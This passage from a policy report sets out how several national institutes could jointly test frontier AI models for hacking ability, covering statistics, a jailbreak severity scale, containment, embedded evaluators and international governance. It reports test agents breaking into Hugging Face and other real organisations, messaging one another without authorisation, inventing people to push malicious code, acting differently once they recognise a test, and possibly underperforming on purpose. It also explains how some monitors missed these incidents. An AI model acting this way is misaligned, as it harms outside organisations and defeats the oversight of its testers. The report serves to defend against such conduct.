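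Access to unreleased models has no such protection. Either the developer or its government can end it, which could leave an institute with no new models to test, however good its methods. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. A British law could require tests before a developer sells a model in Britain, but it would do little about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there.

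Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, went further. He thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal counts against the strongest version of this view, since a government determined to keep its models from Britain would probably not have given way within weeks. But it took talks between ministers, officials and company leaders to restore what had been routine, and few importing countries could get that much attention.

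Britain also had testing capacity to offer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). When the US government leaves UK AISI out, it loses the help of a larger and more stable team. A country that only wants to read the results has no comparable argument for early access, though it could develop one by becoming very good at a single kind of test, such as checking safeguards in its own languages.

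## Designing a joint test that several countries can trust

Governments can rely on one another's test results only if they agree on the method before anyone runs the model. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes gave OpenAI's o1 different hacking puzzles and disagreed about whether it was better at hacking than older models. With a joint specification, they would have known in advance which puzzles counted.

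Suppose five national institutes have six weeks to test an unreleased model. They should first decide which threats to test for, because the threats determine which versions of the model they need.

### Threats and versions of the model

| Threat | Version the institutes need | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who misuses an account | The public version, with every safeguard on | How often jailbreaks work, and what they unlock |
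| Attacker inside a vetted partner's account | The partner version, with fewer safeguards | What he could do before the developer noticed |
| Thief who has the weights | A version with no filters and no trained refusals | The most the model can do |
| Agent that exceeds its instructions | The version the developer's staff use, with its usual tools and monitoring | How often it acts out of bounds, and whether anyone notices |

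A developer that promises a model "without safeguards" may only switch off the filters around it and leave its safety training in place. Anthropic did this in the cyber evaluations described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which isn't trained to refuse. Someone who stole the model could train the refusals away, so institutes that test only with the filters off may underestimate what a thief could do with it.

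If there is time to test only one version, the helpful-only one is probably the best choice for a joint test. It gives an upper limit on what any kind of attacker could do with the model, and the result stays valid if the developer later changes its filters. The argument for testing the public version is that most attackers will have to use it.

The institutes can test the model without holding its weights if the developer runs it on its own servers and removes the safeguards for the testers' accounts. This avoids creating five more places from which the weights could be stolen. The specification should identify the exact checkpoint, because Mythos Preview improved between two British tests while keeping the same name. If the developer continues training the model, the institutes should repeat some of the tests on the version it releases.

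### Time, computing power and tasks

Short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, complained in 2025 that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

The time limit on each run also affects the results. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve UK AISI's hardest range, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of those successes into failures. At $429 each, 50 such runs would cost about $21,000, which is cheap for a government. Running them one after another would take about 89 days, so the institutes would have to run perhaps ten at a time, which would take about nine days.

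Giving every model the same budget makes the comparison fair, and a very large budget shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve. The institutes can do both by letting each run continue for a long time and recording if and when it succeeds. They can then report the success rates after 10, 24 and 60 hours from the same runs.

More computing power also makes the test riskier. Agents that used very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people responsible for containment should therefore approve the test's computing budget.

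The main choice in designing the tasks is whether to make them public or secret. Anyone can check a result on public tasks, but developers can train on them, and an agent that gets online can look up the answers. Secret tasks avoid these problems, but other countries have to trust whoever wrote them. A reasonable compromise is a common set that all five institutes run, plus secret tasks that each institute writes in its own speciality.

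A person should solve every task by the intended route before a model tries it. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The benchmark has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Stuck agents looked for help elsewhere, so an impossible task wastes runs and encourages an agent to go outside the test's limits.

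The test of the public version needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, and harmless work such as installing fixes. A filter that blocks everything would pass a test containing only harmful requests, but it would be useless to a hospital. The institutes should report how many requests the filter blocks in each group.

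### Comparing the model with the tools attackers already have

A model adds danger only to the extent that it lets attackers do something new, or do something they already could faster or more cheaply. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have been very valuable to attackers, but one that finds it today adds no danger because every scanner already detects it.

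The institutes have to decide which existing tools to use for the comparison:

- Ordinary hacking tools show what AI adds in general, but they make almost any new model look alarming.
- The best open-weight model shows what an attacker has whatever governments do. For a decision about restricting access, this is the most useful comparison.
- The best closed model on sale shows what attackers would gain if its safeguards failed too.
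- The developer's previous model is the easiest to arrange and shows how fast that company is moving. It reveals little about what attackers gain if a rival is ahead.

The testers should put as much effort into the older model as into the new one. An attacker would retrain an open model and connect it to good tools. If the testers run the older model without retraining or good tools, the new model will seem to add more to an attacker's abilities than it does.

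Overall scores can also understate what a new model adds. Suppose that on 100 tasks the new model solves 60 and the best open model solves 50, with 45 in common. The scores differ by 10, but the new model lets attackers do 15 tasks that the open model can't. The report should describe those 15 tasks by type, since they may include the ones that matter most to a power company. It should also give the cost per success, because a model that is no better but ten times cheaper lets a criminal attack ten times as many targets on the same budget.

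The institutes need to state when they made the comparison. Open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones in 2026, so a gap they measure in January may have closed by May.

### A draft severity scale for jailbreaks

A common test also needs a common scale for how bad a result is. In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

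| Criterion | What it measures | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he has | Highest if it greatly helps experts do severe damage; a zero ends the scoring at level 0 |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack the same technique works on | Zero if it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs once he knows the technique | Higher if the model does more of the work |
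| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Highest if it is public; zero if it takes specialists months to find or a trusted person keeps it secret |

The sum gives a provisional level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if nobody can block it soon, or if it is more serious when combined with another jailbreak.

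Outsiders seem to have published little detailed criticism of the draft. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* suggests that the draft's designers could learn from two decades of scoring software flaws. The best-known score, CVSS, rates a flaw's severity but doesn't predict whether anyone will exploit it. Defenders who fix flaws strictly in order of severity can therefore waste time on flaws that no attacker uses. Other systems now estimate the chance of exploitation or recommend what to do, and a jailbreak scale may need similar additions.

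The draft adds the scores together, so a low one can offset a high one even when the high one describes the real danger. For example, a devastating jailbreak known only to a trusted researcher gets no points for discoverability, though a criminal might find it the next day. Reviewers can correct this by raising the level, but the result then depends on their judgement, and a common scale is supposed to reduce that dependence.

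Anthropic also has an interest in the first criterion. If Anthropic is right that older models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, the Amazon finding that led to the American order would score zero. Measuring capability gain is still sensible, but the developer shouldn't decide which capabilities attackers already have. In a joint test, each institute could score every jailbreak before seeing the others' scores. If one institute gives a jailbreak a 1 and another gives the same jailbreak a 3, the definitions are too vague to base a decision on.

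### How many runs are enough

AI models don't succeed or fail consistently, so a test is a sample. Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's "The Last Ones" range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates fit such results reasonably well. The Wilson interval works for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

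Here n is the number of runs, p is the share that succeeded, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| 15 of 50 | 19% to 44% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |

The intervals for the April and May versions overlap widely. If the two were equally capable and nine of their 20 combined runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The first range alone therefore could not show that the newer version was better, though UK AISI also had evidence from a second range, which the newer version finished and the older one had failed. With 50 runs of each version and the same success rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for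 the gap.

A model can also score zero on a task it is able to do. One that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all ten runs in about 11% of ten-run tests (0.8^10), so "no success in ten runs" is a poor definition of safe. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many runs, and the best practical reason for institutes to test together is that they can share those runs.

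The institutes should fix the number of runs in advance, so that nobody stops when the result looks convenient. They also have to decide how to count runs that crash. If an institute starts 15 runs, of which 4 crash and 11 succeed, the success rate is 100% of the completed runs but 73% of those it started. Leaving out the crashes is fair if the computers failed at random, but not if the model tends to crash them when it is stuck.

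### When five institutes may pool their runs

If each of the five institutes does 10 runs and the total is 15 successes in 50, the interval is 19% to 44%, much narrower than any institute could get from its own 10 runs. But the pooled figure is meaningful only if they all used the same checkpoint, safeguards, tools, instructions, time limit and scoring rule.

Suppose that the five institutes do ten runs each and record 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 successes. Chance easily explains differences of that size, so they can pool the runs if their set-ups also match. If they record 0, 1, 2, 5 and 7, the total is still 15, but chance would produce such a wide spread well under 1% of the time. The set-ups probably differed, in which case the pooled interval of 19% to 44% doesn't apply to any test that an institute actually ran. The institutes should publish five separate results until they find out what differed.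 Similar results don't prove that the set-ups matched, because ten runs each are too few to detect a moderate difference.

For a threat assessment, the institute with 7 successes may have the most important result. An attacker will copy the best method, so the average over worse methods matters little. But the best result may be luck. If the true rate is 30% everywhere, the chance that at least one of five institutes records 6 or more successes is about 21%. The other institutes should therefore repeat the test with the most successful set-up before anyone relies on the result.

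The runs must also be independent, meaning that one agent can't learn from another. UK AISI's cyber test of July 2026 didn't meet this condition, because one agent left accounts and other material on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In that test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs. The formula would give an interval of about 11% to 35%, but that interval would be wrong because some runs built on earlier ones. Every run should start in a fresh environment, with no trace of the others.

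### Reporting results without giving away the tasks

The report should state which version the institutes tested, how long each run lasted, what the comparison models scored and what went wrong. It should list every run, including the failures, and say what the testers couldn't examine. Even if a foreign minister reads only the headline figure, her experts will need these details to decide whether to believe it.

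An institute that keeps its tasks secret can still publish how many of each type the model solved, but nobody outside it can tell whether it swapped tasks after seeing the results. Each institute therefore gives the others a cryptographic hash of each task file before the test, so that swaps can be detected. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor whom all the institutes accept can later check that the files still match their hashes.

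A hash doesn't show that the tasks were good. To let others check their quality, each institute could allow one cleared expert from another country to inspect a random sample. It could also publish old tasks once it has replaced them, so that outsiders can judge its work later.

Secret test tasks are harder to hide from the developer than from the other governments, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can record every task the testers send. The contract should forbid the developer to train on the tasks and should set a date for deleting the records. To check compliance, the institutes can compare the next model's scores on the old secret tasks with its scores on new ones of the same difficulty. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests that the old ones leaked.

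If a model finds a real flaw in widely used software during the test, the institutes should first tell the people who can repair it. They can delay the public report until the flaw is fixed.

### Keeping the test contained

Three sets of incidents in 2026 harmed or threatened outsiders during testing.

| Tester | Internet access | Longest delay before the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI intended none | 11 days after the agents got back online |
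| Anthropic, in tests that Irregular built | Anthropic intended none, but a set-up mistake left it open | About seven months |
| UK AISI | Deliberately open | Up to three days |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

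OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which both it and Irregular believed was true. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August in test records that its first review had missed. A much larger search then found no other case as serious.

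UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times on seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but the human maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real-world harm. It had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and admits it did not revisit that choice quickly enough as models improved.

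Afterwards Anthropic asked everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it describes in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Together with the three cases, they suggest these requirements for a joint test:

- **Isolation.** The test environment has no internet connection except to the model, and one named institute checks this before every evaluation. Copies of the tools an agent needs can go inside. If a test really requires the internet, all five institutes have to approve it.
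- **A trial escape.** Under close human supervision, the model first looks for weaknesses in the environment, inside a second sealed one, with an instruction to stop and report any it finds.
- **Stated limits.** The instructions tell the agent which systems it may touch. They give orders ("do not use the internet") and don't make claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the limits watches the agent's actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the agent crosses them. OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity.
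- **Notice.** The institute tells the affected organisation, that country's cyber agency, the developer and the other institutes within 24 hours. All five stop testing that version until they know the cause.

Naming a single institute to check the isolation matters because Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about who had internet access, and there is more room for misunderstanding among five institutes. The 24-hour limit is strict but realistic. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified those affected on the Monday, and a malicious program can spread widely over a weekend.

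The monitor should check the agent's network traffic as well as its written reasoning, because traffic is harder to explain away. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents, one kind that reviews the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was a simulation.

Somebody must also be able to act on a warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In a joint test, each institute's duty officer should have authority to stop every run.

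### Testing before there is a product

A rule that requires tests only before release would not cover models that their developers do not plan to release. A test just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model responsible. Its agents exchanged their first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training and two months before the break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has an internal model, Model 2, that is more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

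Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a final test also misses risks that depend on the company. Whether an agent does damage depends partly on whether the developer monitors all internal use of the agent and how the developer responds to a warning. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells this kind of evaluation, but the events of May to July support it.

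Testing earlier checkpoints as well as the final model would help, because results from several checkpoints can reveal a trend. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as the run went on. Finding such a trend early would give the developer time to change the training, which is much harder a week before launch. OpenAI has already given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

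An early checkpoint is weaker than the finished model, so a good result on it is weak evidence that the finished model is safe. Testing every checkpoint would be expensive and would give outsiders a detailed view of the company's research. A sensible rule might require one test before the developer first lets a new model act as an agent on its internal systems, one midway through any later training run, and one before release. The first test matters most for runaway agents, since the model can do harm as soon as it has access to those systems.

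### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Some developers have since gone further and accepted "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company for months.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff began work on these terms in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Other evaluators have less access,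 and those on the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

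A narrow scope can limit an inquiry as much as rules on what it may publish. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune (2026), although the agents had been communicating since May.

The companies also choose their evaluators, and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Staff may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according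 to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

The evaluators also don't answer to a foreign government or its parliament. That government could ask to place its own experts on the team, but American export law makes this difficult, because showing a British or Japanese official the weights or source code inside a Californian laboratory would probably count as a deemed export. Five governments could more easily agree on an evaluator, pay it from a common fund and require it to send them all the same unredacted report, though they would still need a licence for any controlled details in it.

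### Models that recognise a test

A test is only useful if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. Models sometimes reason in writing about whether their surroundings are real. A model might behave well because it suspects somebody is watching or, believing that nobody can be harmed, do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

During Anthropic's misconfigured test, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious program that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic at first took these statements to show what the model believed. Its researchers later reran the model from points in the record with the evidence changed. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong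 conclusions from the model's own account.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. However, the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the lower rate doesn't show what they would have done on the real internet. Anthropic's routine checks before release had not revealed the original problem.

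The institutes can measure the effect by giving a model the same task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work. Suppose the model goes out of bounds in 3 of 30 runs with the signs and 12 of 30 without them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, so the testers should give little weight to good behaviour in obvious tests. If the two rates are similar, the testers still can't rule out the effect, because the model may have recognised both forms as tests.

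Records of a model's everyday work inside the company are better evidence of how it behaves than tests are, because the work wasn't staged, but only evaluators with deep access can see them. When measuring skill, whether the model recognises the test matters less, as long as it performs as well as it can. To check whether it is holding back, the developer can train it briefly on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it was.

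Clear limits make a test safer, but they might also help a model recognise that it is being tested. An instruction such as "attack only these three machines" carries little of that risk, because companies give human security testers the same instruction before real work. Telling the model that everything around it is fictional is worse, because it reveals the test and gives the model a reason to ignore signs that it is attacking a real system.

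## Agreeing what follows from a test result

Governments should agree on how to respond to a test result before they know whose model has exceeded the threshold, because afterwards one of them will be defending its own company.

### What to settle before the test

The agreement needs a threshold for test results that triggers action. For example, action could follow if a model completes an attack on a well-defended simulated network in more than 20% of runs and the best open-weight model can't do the same.

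A test is only a sample, so governments must also decide whether an uncertain result leads to release or delay. Suppose the institutes do 50 runs. Under a lenient rule, they delay a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate lies above 20%, which requires at least 16 successes. Under a strict rule, they release it only if the whole interval lies below 20%, which allows at most 4 successes. A model with 5 to 15 successes would be released under the lenient rule and delayed under the strict one. With ten runs, no result could clear a model under the strict rule, because the interval would be too wide.

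The strict rule seems right for a short delay, which does little harm if it proves unnecessary, but a restriction that lasts for months needs stronger evidence.

The agreement also has to name who may delay or limit the release, which in practice means the developer or its home government. The simplest method is a clause in the testing contract. The developer promises that if the model crosses the threshold, it will delay the release for up to 30 days or release the model only to vetted defenders. This doesn't require a new law, and the developer knows the terms before it hands over the model.

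The delay should end automatically unless the governments renew it on new evidence. Otherwise a cautious official can leave it in place simply by doing nothing. Equally, a decision to release shouldn't be final. Any of these events should reopen the case:

- The developer changes the model or gives it much more computing power per task.
- Somebody finds a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of attacks.
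- The model, or an agent built on it, breaks into a real system.
- An open-weight model reaches the same level, in which case the governments should consider lifting the restriction.

The governments may also disagree about the result. Suppose five of them vote, and each has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one. If they judge independently, the voting rule has these effects:

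| Votes needed for a delay | Chance of delaying a dangerous model | Chance of delaying a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Two of five | 99% | 8% |
| Three of five | 94% | 1% |
| All five | 33% | Under 0.01% |

Requiring all five governments to agree before a model is delayed would let most dangerous models through, while two in five harmless models would be delayed if one government's objection were enough. A reasonable compromise is to let any two governments start a 30-day delay and require three to extend it. The five would be looking at the same data, however, so their mistakes would overlap more than the table assumes. Some would also vote to protect their own developers or to hold back a rival's.

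The home government could still refuse to act on the vote, so it should promise in advance either to carry out the decision or, within two days, to publish its reasons for refusing. If it refused, the release could go ahead, but hospitals and power companies elsewhere would know to prepare.

### Advice, recognition or a common decision

Governments could attach these rules to three arrangements, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

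| Arrangement | Who decides on the release | What a dependent country gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the developer | The developer | A warning, if the testers publish one | The developer can ignore it |
| Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test | Each country, for its own market | Results that it could not produce itself | Refusing a model at home doesn't keep it from attackers abroad |
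| A common body with power to decide | The members, by vote | A vote, and perhaps a delay | The supplier countries have to give up some control |

UK AISI and CAISI currently offer developers advice. This works well when the developer can fix a flaw in the safeguards in a day or two, but much less well when the fix would mean missing a launch. A simple improvement would be to require developers to answer each serious finding in writing before release, with a copy to every government that took part in the testing. A developer could still reject the advice, but it would have to explain why to people who can judge the explanation.

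### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on mutual recognition for decades. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed examines the design in detail and certifies it. Other authorities then check mainly the new or unusual features, so they don't repeat years of work. The United States and the European Union have had an agreement to do this since 2011.

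The Boeing 737 MAX severely strained this system. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities later found that the FAA had received information about the software in fragments, which made it hard for its staff to see the software's full effect.

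After the second crash, other authorities stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union a day later, and the United States the day after that. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The European regulator did its own review and test flights and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume flights until January 2023. Europe still recognises FAA approvals, but its officials have since examined American designs more closely.

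Testing institutes could copy two safeguards from this. A country that accepts another's test should keep the right to repeat part of it and the right to suspend recognition quickly after an accident. It should also ask how much of the work the developer did, because an institute that relies on the developer to say which version was tested is in much the same position as the FAA was with Boeing.

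Refusing to recognise a foreign test result protects a country less from an AI model than from an aircraft. A regulator can protect its own public by grounding an aircraft, which then can't carry passengers in that country. But if Australia refuses to recognise an American test of a model, hackers in a third country can still use the model against Australian hospitals. Mutual recognition therefore mainly helps a country decide what its own defenders may buy.

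Aircraft change slowly, and regulators can learn from past accidents. They want catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have agreed methods for estimating this rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Aircraft failures are also mostly accidental, whereas an attacker looks for cases the testers overlooked.

### The IAEA and a common body

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has proposed an international institution for AI and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a similar body for "technological stability", according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

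Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure it, install seals and cameras, and check whether any is missing. They try to detect the loss of about 8 kg of plutonium, roughly what the agency thinks a first bomb might take. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's 35-member board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't close a plant or impose sanctions itself. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later.

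This system depends on plutonium being scarce, heavy and hard to make. Someone can copy model weights in minutes and leave the original intact, so an inspector who counted the files would find none missing. The nearest equivalent to a nuclear plant is a large data centre, which is much easier to find than a file.

Nuclear diplomacy is also slow. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. At that pace, a body that began considering an AI model today would decide only after many newer generations had replaced it.

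The comparison is most awkward over who gets inspected, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they have offered. An AI body on the same terms would have very little authority over the United States and China, the two countries that build frontier models, and full authority over countries that build none.

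Even without the power to stop releases, a common body could keep the shared test tasks, check that national institutes follow the method, and call governments together when a model crosses the threshold. Giving it power over releases makes sense only if both supplier countries join, and neither seems likely to agree to that soon.

### Steps that reach dependent countries

A decision about one model's release mostly concerns the developer and its government. But countries that depend on the same software also need practical help, beginning with early access to the model for the people who can repair that software. Access should go to the software's maintainers, wherever they live. If hospitals in ten countries use a library that three volunteers in Poland maintain, those volunteers need the model more than most ministries do. They'll probably also need computing time and someone to sort the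 bug reports, or early access will just add to their backlog.

Flaws that the test finds in real products need coordinated disclosure, in which the maintainers are told first and everybody receives the fix at the same time. Deciding who else should know before the fix is ready is the difficult part. If each of 30 governments has a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance that at least one does is 45%, compared with 10% for five governments.

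The other governments still need time to prepare, but they can do so without the details. The institute can tell them that an urgent update to a particular product is coming on Tuesday, so that they have technicians on duty to install it. It should warn them all at the same time, including those that took no part in the test.

Finally, every country needs an incident channel with a named office that answers at any hour. OpenAI's late warning about the Medicare statistics portal went to an inbox for tips from the public. A first message can be short if it gives the system affected, the time, the network addresses the agent used, whether the agent has stopped, and a person to call. Regular practice also helps find faults before a crisis, which is why American and Soviet operators sent hourly tests over the hotline they opened in 1963.

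### Thirty days from delivery to release

Suppose five institutes receive a model 30 days before its planned release. A workable timetable might look like this:

| Days | Testing | What others do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check the version, tools and isolation; run the trial escape | The developer fixes problems with access |
| 4–16 | Do 50 hacking runs, ten at a time, and test the safeguards alongside them | Maintainers hear of any real flaw on the day an institute confirms it |
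| 17–19 | Repeat the most successful set-up; score the results separately, then compare them | The developer corrects factual errors |
| 20 | Vote on whether the model crosses the threshold | The home government prepares its answer, due within two days |
| 21–29 | Retest any repaired safeguards | Vetted defenders and maintainers in all five countries, and in countries that depend on them, use the model |
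| 30 | Publish a short report | The developer releases, limits or delays the model |

The hacking runs take up most of the time. With a limit of 60 hours per run and ten runs at once, 50 runs can take 12.5 days. The older and open-weight models used for comparison don't fit into this schedule, so the institutes have to test them beforehand.

All five institutes also have to start testing at the same time. If American testers went first, as the White House reportedly asked in September, the others might not finish their tests before the vote.

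Thirty days is long enough to make a decision but far too short to repair networks. If defenders need 30 days to find and fix a flaw, ten days of early access would not give them time to finish a fix before release. If it then takes 45 days for half of all systems to install the fix, defenders would need the model 75 days before release to have half of all systems repaired by then.

Early access is still worth having, because safeguards should keep most attackers from using the model's full abilities after release. Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears 120 days after release. With the same repair times, 75% of systems have the fix by then if defenders got the model on release day, 79% if they got it on day 20, and 84% if they got it on delivery. Access on delivery protects the most systems, but it gives outsiders a model that nobody has tested for runaway behaviour.

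The schedule also leaves no time for a second full test. If the developer retrains the model on day 22 to remove a dangerous skill, the institutes can repeat a few tasks but not all 50 runs. They also cannot find out in a month how an agent behaves over half a year of ordinary work. If an agent escapes during testing, the release has to be postponed.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later the count had reached 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

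The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call is not binding and, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and starts no testing programme.

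The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. President Trump told the UN that week that his country would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said the speed of progress was no reason to limit it through new global governance structures. According to reporter.gr, the countries pushing hardest for safeguards mostly use AI rather than build it, which limits what they can enforce.

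### The Paris Call

On 9 November, France assembled a different group, this time including companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and Britain. It also names nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) reproduces Canada's version of the list, which has only six governments but adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society groups.

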